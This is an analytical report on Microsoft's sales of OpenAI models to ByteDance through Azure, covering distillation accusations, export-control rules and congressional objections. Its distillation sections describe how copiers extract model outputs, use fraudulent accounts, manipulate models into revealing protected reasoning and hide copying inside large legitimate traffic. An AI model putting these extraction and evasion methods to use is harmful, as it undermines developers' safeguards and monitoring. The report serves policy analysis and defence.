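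Microsoft also cut back its support for ordinary users, deciding to stop outsourcing after-sales support to its joint venture Wicresoft. In April 2025 Wicresoft was about to end its operations in China and lay off about 2,000 people, according to Reuters' *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*, which cited the Chinese outlet Caijing.

### Why it stayed

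Three people told Reuters that Microsoft stayed because it had built a profitable business serving Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, that need Western technology for their operations abroad. By the mid-2020s this had become Microsoft's largest business connected to China, although two of the three stressed that it was small by Microsoft's standards. Engineers in Beijing can also send requests to GPT, so The Next Web slightly oversimplified when it wrote that the customer is Chinese but the workload is not.

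Sales of OpenAI's models were probably not the main reason for Microsoft's 2023 decision to stay in China. Microsoft was only beginning to sell them to Chinese companies that year, and even in March 2024 TikTok was paying for them at a rate of about $240 million a year. Unless executives were betting on future AI sales, they must have decided to stay largely because of the ordinary cloud computing business. The growth in AI sales since then has given Microsoft another reason to stay.

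Reuters did not report how profitable the business is. According to the ifeng commentary, it has high margins and needs few assets. That is hard to believe of the AI part, because Microsoft has to pay for data centres full of expensive chips to run the models, and until April 2026 it also owed OpenAI a share of the sales. The business does need few assets inside China, because the computers are elsewhere. If relations between the US and China broke down, Microsoft would have less to lose in China than a company with factories there.

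Microsoft also wanted access to China's engineers, according to two of the three people. Its research laboratory in Beijing trained people who later held senior positions at Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime and DeepSeek. But US export controls now keep Microsoft's engineers in China from using some of the most advanced chips and AI models. Microsoft has also told Congress that it does not do sensitive research there, such as work on quantum computing. It considered closing the laboratory but instead moved some of the best researchers abroad, opening laboratories in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo.

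In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 top engineers in China jobs in the United States and three other Western countries, and about a third accepted. The company confirmed that it had offered transfers that year but gave no details. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. The refusals to move strengthen the case for keeping offices in China, because many of these engineers will not work for Microsoft elsewhere.

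The ByteDance account also helped Microsoft keep its staff in China. About 17% of them left each year in the mid-2010s. Crozier said Microsoft cut this to less than 10% by offering people opportunities abroad and developing new businesses, including its work for ByteDance. He left the China job in 2021, so that work must have been cloud services that ByteDance bought before it bought GPT.

A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking gave similar reasons to Bloomberg's Ford and Hawkins, saying that a presence in China helps the company keep up with local innovations and serve multinational customers.

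Microsoft's spokesperson did not address Reuters' questions about the debate over leaving, but said that every international supplier faces the same regulatory conditions and that Microsoft is still committed to China. Microsoft attributed the state of its Chinese business to competition, regulation and technology trends. ByteDance did not answer questions about its relationship with Microsoft.

The business may not last. Analysts told Reuters that it depends on suppliers such as OpenAI, and that Chinese companies do not need Azure if they use domestic models like Kimi, which are much cheaper and increasingly competitive. Microsoft's licence protects its supply of OpenAI's models until 2032, but it does not oblige ByteDance to keep buying them. Microsoft also depends on its customers doing well abroad. The Next Web reported that Shein's advisers were proposing to list it in Hong Kong at a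 valuation of less than $30 billion, far below its peak.

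## The dispute over copying OpenAI's models, 2025 and 2026

In the months before November 2026, OpenAI complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models, meaning that they trained their own models on its models' answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US government agencies have also publicly accused at least six Chinese developers of distillation. None of these accusers appears to have named ByteDance, and there is no public evidence that the copying was done through Azure. But ByteDance probably buys more answers from OpenAI's models than any other Chinese company, and Microsoft cannot easily tell whether a customer is saving the answers to train a competitor.

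### How distillation works and how well

To distil a model, a developer first writes or collects many questions and tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce those answers one token at a time. If the teacher's reply to a complaint contains the word "refund" where the student gave that word a 5% chance, training adjusts the student's weights to make "refund" more likely there. After many similar examples, the student may give it a 60% chance.

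A company that owns both models can also copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold much more information than the text. An API customer usually gets only the text. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a short paper from an industry body for AI safety, explains that with text alone, the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

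Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and some open models have licences that allow anyone to distil them. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone copies a model covertly or against its developer's terms.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested how well distillation works, using its own reasoning model R1 as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which contained worked reasoning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series by reinforcement learning instead, in which the model attempts problems itself and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

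| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's examples | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The larger student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests, although it was about a twentieth of R1's size. The same model did much worse when trained by trial and error. The smallest student did badly at science, where random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options.

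A model's style is easier to copy than its factual knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's, but the copies had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge. Distillation seems to work best when the model being trained already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs to learn how to use it.

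Distillation also does not make a model much better than the one it learns from. DeepSeek concluded that further progress would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. ByteDance could therefore use GPT's answers to catch up more cheaply, but it would need its own research to overtake OpenAI.

Safeguards may not transfer either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warned that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep protections such as those that stop people from using a model to develop bioweapons. A student model can learn to refuse such requests if its training examples include refusals, but a developer collecting examples of good programming has no particular reason to include refusals.

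The student models in DeepSeek's experiment trained on R1's full reasoning, but OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning from API customers. An ordinary answer from GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore a less useful training example than one from R1, and copiers have tried to get the reasoning too.

### Why ordinary use can look like copying

Suppose ByteDance asks GPT to grade 100,000 replies from a customer-service chatbot and explain each grade. Its engineers could use the grades to decide which version of the chatbot to release, or as rewards to train a new model. Microsoft would receive the same requests either way, because ByteDance would use the grades on its own computers.

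The Frontier Model Forum lists several techniques for adversarial distillation, including this kind of grading, and warns that all of them have harmless uses. Anthropic instead looks for warning signs across many requests, mainly a massive volume concentrated in a few areas, very repetitive wording, and content especially valuable for training a model.

Some ordinary products would show the first two signs. If TikTok sent GPT 100 million comments a day to check for abuse, the requests would be numerous, narrow and nearly identical apart from the comments. A reviewer would probably recognize them as moderation. Programming requests are much harder to judge, because programming is both an ordinary business use and one of the abilities that copiers most want. Microsoft reportedly believes that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models mainly for tasks including software development. This is a plausible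 innocent explanation, but it doesn't rule out copying.

According to a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the Shanghai developer MiniMax both used Claude Code for its own software work and distilled Claude's programming abilities.

The cost of copying would not stand out on a large customer's bill. The online shop's exchange with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about ten cents, so 800,000 exchanges of that size, matching the number of DeepSeek's examples, would cost $83,000. A customer that spends $1 billion a year spends $83,000 every 44 minutes. Even if each exchange were ten times as long, the full set would cost less than that customer normally spends in a day.

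### From R1 to OpenAI's letter to Congress

The public dispute began after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek in a Fox News interview of distilling OpenAI's models, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Bloomberg reported the same week that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. Microsoft told OpenAI about it. Microsoft has therefore helped OpenAI investigate suspected copying before, though that case involved a customer of OpenAI rather than of Microsoft.

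DeepSeek denied part of the accusation during peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which could include text generated by other AI models.

In a letter dated February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of leading American developers, as Taipei Times (2026) reported from a Bloomberg story. OpenAI's evidence included activity by accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

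OpenAI also suspected other Chinese developers and university laboratories of using its models in ways that would help them build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of the accounts or requests involved, so its accusation is hard to compare with the one Anthropic made eleven days later.

### Anthropic's figures

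Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot is the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
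| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and tool use |

DeepSeek attracted the most attention but accounted for only about 1% of these exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges were still not trivial, since they equaled almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Some of its requests also asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades without copying Claude's text.

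Anthropic was highly confident that it had identified the right companies, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's evidence is much more specific than what OpenAI has made public, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

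Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports stricter export controls. It argued that distillation lets Chinese developers close a gap that the controls are meant to preserve, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly presents the copying as a response to China's shortage of computing power.

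### GPT-6 Astra and the accusations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, which they described as the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies estimated that it involved billions of tokens across millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

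The agencies' support gives the accusation more weight, but some of the details are wrong or doubtful. Their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have used either in that period, let alone to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers may well have been allowed.

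On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal working that customers do not normally see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating OpenAI's encryption. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI named Moonshot.

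Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used GPT-6 Astra to train new models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story about that report, identified the new models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by the next day, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

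OpenAI had released Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its model on October 17. If the report is right, DeepSeek collected the answers, trained on them and released the result in about six weeks. That is too short to build a large model from scratch, so DeepSeek probably used the answers to improve a model it already had.

It is unclear how the two companies got access to Astra. They could have bought it through resellers, a foreign subsidiary or an Azure account, but no public evidence points to Azure in particular. Blocking them may also have led them to copy other developers' models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun copying Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

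### What ByteDance's absence from the lists means

The agencies named six companies but not ByteDance, which is some evidence in ByteDance's favour. The six included Alibaba, which is about as prominent as ByteDance, so the agencies weren't avoiding large firms. They could also draw on their own intelligence and on information from several American developers.

We can learn less about ByteDance from the accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company mainly sees the requests that reach its own systems, and most of ByteDance's known use of OpenAI's models is through Microsoft. Anthropic did find fraudulent accounts on other companies' clouds as well as its own API, but it was looking for people using Claude, which Microsoft does not sell to Chinese customers. If ByteDance were copying GPT through its Azure account, Microsoft would be best placed to notice.

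Zhang Yiming's policy against distillation also counts in ByteDance's favour. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, dated the policy to the year of the Project Seed dispute, which fits ByteDance's account of it. But The Verge's evidence suggested that some employees had continued distilling. Even if ByteDance is sincere about the policy, it still has to enforce it among thousands of engineers.

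### OpenAI's complaints and Microsoft's answer

OpenAI reportedly complained to Microsoft about Chinese firms in general, and ChinaTechNews found no accusation against ByteDance in the report. OpenAI may suspect ByteDance without evidence, or it may object to the sales because any large Chinese developer could copy its models.

Microsoft says publicly that its terms prohibit customers from using the models to build competing products and that automated systems monitor for this. *字节跳动拟增购5亿美元Azure云服务引OpenAI不满* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of distillation by ByteDance. The source is weak because DoNews warns readers that an AI model generated the item. The claim is plausible but needs better confirmation.

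Even if Microsoft has found no copying, it matters how closely it looked. Ford and Hawkins reported that customers in China face no heightened monitoring. Automated checks that work well for a small customer could miss copying by ByteDance, whose normal traffic is enormous. For example, the US agencies advise sellers to watch for "enterprise-scale throughput", but every very large enterprise customer would trigger that warning.

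Microsoft can reasonably argue that it should judge customers by their behaviour, not their nationality. A Chinese hotel chain that uses GPT to answer guests is no more likely to train a competing model than a French one. But that principle is a poor argument against closer checks on ByteDance, Tencent, Ant Group and Meituan, which all develop their own models. Microsoft could monitor all large customers that develop models more strictly, wherever they are based.

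Each company has a financial interest in its position, because Microsoft now keeps all the revenue from these sales. OpenAI also probably depends on Microsoft for information about what Azure's customers do, because Microsoft runs the service and manages their accounts.

### The House report and the Frontier Model Forum

In a joint report published on November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The committees' chairmen wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' answers.

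The investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists distillation as one of several topics, alongside the models' origin, data and training. Over seven months, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers.

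The committees drew on the September advisory, so their report is not fully independent support for the earlier accusations. The report's description of fraudulent accounts also doesn't fit ByteDance's purchases from Microsoft, which ByteDance makes under its own name.

The recommendations fall into five groups:

- Build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.
- Find out which models American organisations are running.
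- Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
- Impose costs on illicit extraction.
- Set lasting rules and work with allies.

More information sharing could affect Microsoft directly if it led the company to tell OpenAI about suspicious Azure customers. Penalties for extraction would affect ByteDance only if someone found evidence against it.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, pointed out that American companies also build on Chinese models. This weakens the idea that only Chinese developers benefit from the other side's work. But building a product on an open model under its licence is different from training on a closed model's answers when its terms forbid it.

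AI companies already cooperate against copying through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum published its paper on distillation in February 2026, the same day Anthropic made its accusations. The forum wanted the paper to help the industry develop shared norms and better defences without discouraging legitimate uses. The paper did not propose rules on selling to Chinese companies, so Microsoft can support the forum's work and still sell to ByteDance.

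Anthropic also shares technical signs of copying with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. This works well against fraudulent accounts, because several sellers can compare what they see and recognise the same operator. It is less useful for ByteDance's Azure account, because the customer's identity is already known and only Microsoft has the records. Microsoft would have to be careful about giving a large customer's confidential requests to OpenAI, which competes with both Microsoft and ByteDance.

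### A known customer or thousands of anonymous accounts

ByteDance is probably a smaller risk than the accounts Anthropic found. Microsoft knows who ByteDance is, has a contract with it and could cut off a service that ByteDance's products rely on. ByteDance also has a large business abroad that American sanctions could damage. An operator of fraudulent accounts has much less to lose and can open another account when a seller closes one.

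But ByteDance could copy far more if it chose to. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across all three campaigns. At the request size in the earlier example, a customer spending $1 billion a year would send that many in about 15 hours. ByteDance also has the engineers and computing power to make good use of the answers, and it wouldn't need fraudulent accounts to get them.

Knowing the customer's name makes copying easier to punish but not much easier to detect. ByteDance is probably less likely to try copying than the companies on the agencies' list, because it has more to lose. If it did try, the volume of its ordinary requests would make the copying harder to find, and Microsoft would have a strong financial reason not to look closely.

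An outside auditor could reduce this uncertainty by comparing samples of ByteDance's training data with the answers it had received from Azure. This is practical, since ByteDance said in 2023 that it already ran a similar check on its own labelled data. However, an auditor could miss answers that ByteDance had rewritten. Nobody has reported Microsoft asking for such an audit or ByteDance offering one.

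## Talks on $500 million more and the response in Washington, November 2026

The Information reported on November 18, 2026 that ByteDance was negotiating to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud services, mainly to use OpenAI's models. That day, the House Select Committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing, and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, objected to any sale of AI tools to ByteDance. The next day, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rule clearly covers companies that rent large numbers of chips, but it is unclear whether it covers ByteDance's purchases of API access.

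### A deal of unknown length

The Information cited two people with knowledge of the talks, which it described as advanced. On November 19 Yicai reported that the companies had not completed the deal and that ByteDance had not responded. Nobody appears to have reported by early December that the companies had signed, changed or dropped the deal.

ChinaTechNews and Yicai both reported on the talks but did not say what period the $500 million would cover. Large cloud customers often commit to several years of spending at once. If ByteDance did so here, its annual spending would rise from the reported $1 billion by much less than $500 million.

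| If the $500 million covers | Extra spending per year | Increase on $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $500 million | 50% |
| Two years | $250 million | 25% |
| Three years | $167 million | 17% |
| Five years | $100 million | 10% |

The $1 billion is uncertain too. In June Ford and Hawkins reported that ByteDance was on track to spend more than that each year. Yicai put the spending at nearly $1 billion, not counting the contract under negotiation. The difference between "more than" and "nearly" may be rounding. But the June figure was a projection and could include some spending from this deal, in which case adding the $500 million to it would count some of the money twice.

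ChinaTechNews, summarizing The Information's story, wrote that the deal has angered OpenAI. OpenAI would have received about $100 million from a $500 million purchase at the revenue share Microsoft reportedly paid until April 2026, but it appears to get nothing under the amended contract.

### The House committee's request

The House Select Committee on China requested a bipartisan briefing from Microsoft on the possible deal, according to its press release *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, accused ByteDance of working closely with the Chinese Communist Party and said it was unacceptable for a company with "crucial contracts with the Pentagon" to supply ByteDance with advanced technology. He also said leading American technology companies should not be "playing both sides" of the AI race.

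ByteDance had been using OpenAI's models through Azure since at least 2023, but a reader following the news of the talks could easily conclude that it did not have them yet. The press release said the talks were about selling AI cloud services to ByteDance and allowing it to access OpenAI's models, and CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) opened by saying that Microsoft could allow ByteDance to use the models. If Microsoft abandoned the new deal, ByteDance would still have its existing contract. Microsoft would have to end that contract as well to meet Moolenaar's demand that it sell no AI tools to ByteDance.

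Microsoft, OpenAI, ByteDance, the White House and the Chinese government do not appear to have answered Moolenaar publicly. Microsoft may have replied to the committee in private, which is how companies usually give such briefings. The committee could then learn how much ByteDance spends, what it uses the models for and how Microsoft monitors that use, and none of this would have to become public.

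Moolenaar has little time left as chairman because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The new House will have to decide whether to renew the committee, since select committees must be reauthorized in each Congress. The committee asked for a bipartisan briefing, but its press release quoted only Moolenaar and named no Democrat who had joined the request, so it is unclear whether Democrats will pursue it.

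### What the chip rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, announced the chip rule on November 15. The rule took effect on publication, on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTechNews reported that the requirements began on Monday, November 16, but that was the day the bureau filed the text for public inspection. Because it is an interim final rule, it already applies while the bureau takes comments, until January 19, 2027.

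Earlier rules required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so it covers a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore.

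The control applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work through a network count together, so a cloud company cannot stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two linked buildings.

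A separate rule requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will reach people who are not allowed to have them. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Microsoft can therefore bring chips to its own data centres in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. American companies are not exempt from the remote-access control.

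| What ByteDance does with newly imported chips | Remote-access licence needed? | Country licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 5,000 H100s from a Singaporean company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Rents 500 H100s from the same company | No, if this is its only use there | Yes |
| Rents 5,000 H100s from Microsoft in Singapore | Yes | No, if the reporting conditions are met |
| Uses 5,000 rented H100s in Singapore only to recommend TikTok videos | No, exempt | Depends on who owns the chips |
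| Sends requests to GPT on Microsoft's chips in Singapore | Uncertain | No, if the reporting conditions are met |

The exemption for recommending videos covers "commercial recommender systems", which the bureau judged less of a threat to national security. It could help ByteDance a great deal, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, so ByteDance could not rely on it to train a new version of Doubao.

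Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it could approve some of them.

### Does the rule cover API access?

The rule's summary and opening explanation discuss access to chips and computing power, but not buying a finished model's answers through an API. ByteDance uses Microsoft's chips whenever it sends GPT a request, though it does not control them.

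Some of the wording is broad enough to cover API access. The licence requirement applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a Chinese company. The bureau also wants to prevent the use of chips for "training or running" advanced models, and an API customer has a model run on its behalf. A strict official could argue that API use gives ByteDance indirect access to a lot of computing power.

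However, the bureau describes the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely to train advanced models, which suggests that it is aimed at chip rental rather than API access. The threshold also fits chip rental much better, because a renter has a set number of chips for a set time. On an API, the same chip can process requests from ByteDance, a French bank and a Brazilian shop within the same second. To apply the threshold, Microsoft would have to work out each customer's share of its chips' capacity, which would change throughout the day.

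ByteDance's use is probably large enough to exceed the threshold if API access counts. Suppose only a tenth of its $1 billion a year pays for H100 time, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. At that rate a chip costs $26,280 a year, so $100 million would pay for about 3,800 chips, five times the threshold. Microsoft might stay below it by spreading the work over many unlinked data centres. It might also be able to serve ByteDance from the United States, because the rule controls chips exported or transferred abroad.

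The more natural reading is that the rule covers chip rental and not ordinary API access, but Microsoft cannot be certain enough of this to ignore the rule. If the bureau took the broader view, Microsoft could need a licence by February for both existing and new sales to ByteDance. Cloud companies can ask the bureau to clarify this during the comment period. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and how data centres are added together.

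Getting a clear answer may be harder than usual because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but other parts of the government wrote it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

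The same rule removed a control that came closer to covering OpenAI's models themselves. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights. That control would probably not have stopped Microsoft's sales, because API customers never receive the weights. With it repealed, the main known reason GPT cannot run on servers in Beijing is now Microsoft's reported agreement with OpenAI.

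China's proposed export controls make a similar distinction. In October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including large language models. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the restrictions would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). They would apply when a company transfers the technology or deploys it on servers abroad. A US restriction on API access would go further than China's proposal.

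### The paused $480 million loan

The rule has already affected ByteDance's plans to rent chips. Aolani Cloud, the Singapore company that wanted to borrow $480 million for Nvidia chips, planned to install them in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. Bloomberg reported on November 17 that banks had paused work on the loan. According to ChinaTechNews' summary, bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out, and some called the loan dead. DBS, the Singaporean bank arranging it, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its lenders to complete the project while complying with the rule.

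Aolani would almost certainly need both licences. Its headquarters is not in the United States, and its data centre would be in one of the five listed countries. It would also far exceed the threshold for remote access. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the loan would buy 12,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, that would be about 16 times the limit.

A bank has good reason to stop at this point. Aolani would repay the loan with the income from renting out the chips, and it could not rent them to ByteDance without a licence. Aolani might find another customer, but probably not as quickly or on the same terms. The bureau could still approve the project, so pausing the loan makes more sense than refusing it.

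ChinaTechNews reported the stalled loan and the Azure talks together, which suggests that ByteDance might be buying more from Microsoft because it is losing access to chips. This is possible for work that either GPT or Doubao could do. For example, if ByteDance lacks the chips to run Doubao for customers in Indonesia, it could pay Microsoft to serve them with GPT. But API access can't replace the chips ByteDance wants for training its own models. The talks were also already advanced three days after the bureau announced the rule, so they must have started before the announcement. ByteDance may have expected some restrictions, but nobody has reported that this led to the talks.

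### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers were already interested in Azure before the November talks. In the summer of 2026, some were targeting a "cloud AI loophole" that lets ByteDance, Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent use American models without importing restricted chips, according to *China's AI Rise Sparks Security Concerns and Regulatory Scrutiny*, from the investor news feed SentiSense. *Microsoft Sells OpenAI Models to Major Chinese Tech Firms Through Azure*, from Particle.news, also mentioned efforts to tighten rules for cloud companies. Both are brief summaries of other outlets' reporting, so they are weak evidence of what any particular bill would do.

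The best-known proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology much as it controls shipments. The Senate does not appear to have passed it. If it became law, officials would still have to decide whether to restrict API access or only chip rental.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically against distillation either. Such a law could punish a company that trains a competing model on GPT's answers without permission, but it would not by itself stop Microsoft from selling those answers. The joint House report of November 20 recommended penalties for illicit extraction, which would fall on the copier rather than the seller. To stop the sales to ByteDance, Congress would have to restrict who may buy access to a model, as Anthropic does in its terms.

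Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and a member of the new Congress will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then set the agenda in both chambers, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The case against the sales

Moolenaar's committee is concerned that American companies are helping China catch up in AI. Microsoft's sales could do this even if ByteDance never copies a model, by making ByteDance's programmers faster. Microsoft reportedly believes that software development is one of ByteDance's main uses of the models. As a made-up example, if GPT saved 50,000 ByteDance programmers 5% of their time, the company would gain the equivalent of 2,500 programmers. If one in ten programmers worked on AI, ByteDance's AI teams would gain the equivalent of 250 people.

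A ban would probably slow ByteDance down, at least until Chinese models improved. ByteDance has its own models and access to Kimi, but it reportedly still wants to spend another $500 million, mainly on OpenAI's models. That is fairly strong evidence that it finds OpenAI's models better for something important. However, analysts told Reuters in August 2026 that Chinese models such as Kimi were much cheaper and increasingly competitive. If they are nearly as good as GPT, a ban would do ByteDance little harm.

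Moolenaar went further and accused Microsoft of being ready to "arm" ByteDance. The press release gave no evidence that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models for military purposes or passed their answers to the Chinese government. Anthropic has made a more careful version of this argument, pointing out that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. This is a reason to worry about what ByteDance could do in future, but it applies to every large Chinese company and does not show that ByteDance has done anything wrong.

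Moolenaar also objected on grounds of loyalty, arguing that a company with Pentagon contracts, on which the military depends, should not also be helping a Chinese competitor. He did not claim that buying API access lets ByteDance into the computers that Microsoft runs for the American military, and it does not. Microsoft could answer that it sells to both under American law, as many large suppliers do.

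The contracts matter more as a source of pressure. The Pentagon could ask Microsoft to limit its sales to China as a condition of future work, without waiting for Congress or a new export rule. ByteDance accounts for about 0.3% of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft might well agree if it thought its government business was at risk. Moolenaar did not propose such a condition in his statement.

Microsoft's sales also weaken OpenAI's policy on China. ChinaTechNews described them as a route around OpenAI's ban, which is accurate for ByteDance's offices in Beijing. The sales also make OpenAI's enforcement less effective, as they did when OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in 2023.

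OpenAI's own sales make this objection less convincing. In *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, Constantin (2026) called the two companies' sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore a gap in US export controls. OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about which Chinese-owned companies may buy OpenAI's models, where they may buy them, and who decides. Moolenaar's objection to playing both sides would also apply to OpenAI and Google, and a ban that covered only Microsoft would not stop their sales.

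### The case for the sales

The simplest argument for Microsoft is that the deal would make money, but that is a better reason for a sales team to want it than for the US government to allow it. Reuters' sources called Microsoft's business with Chinese companies abroad profitable. Even if the whole $500 million fell in one year, though, it would be about 0.15% of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 revenue, and Microsoft could probably sell much of the computing power to someone else.

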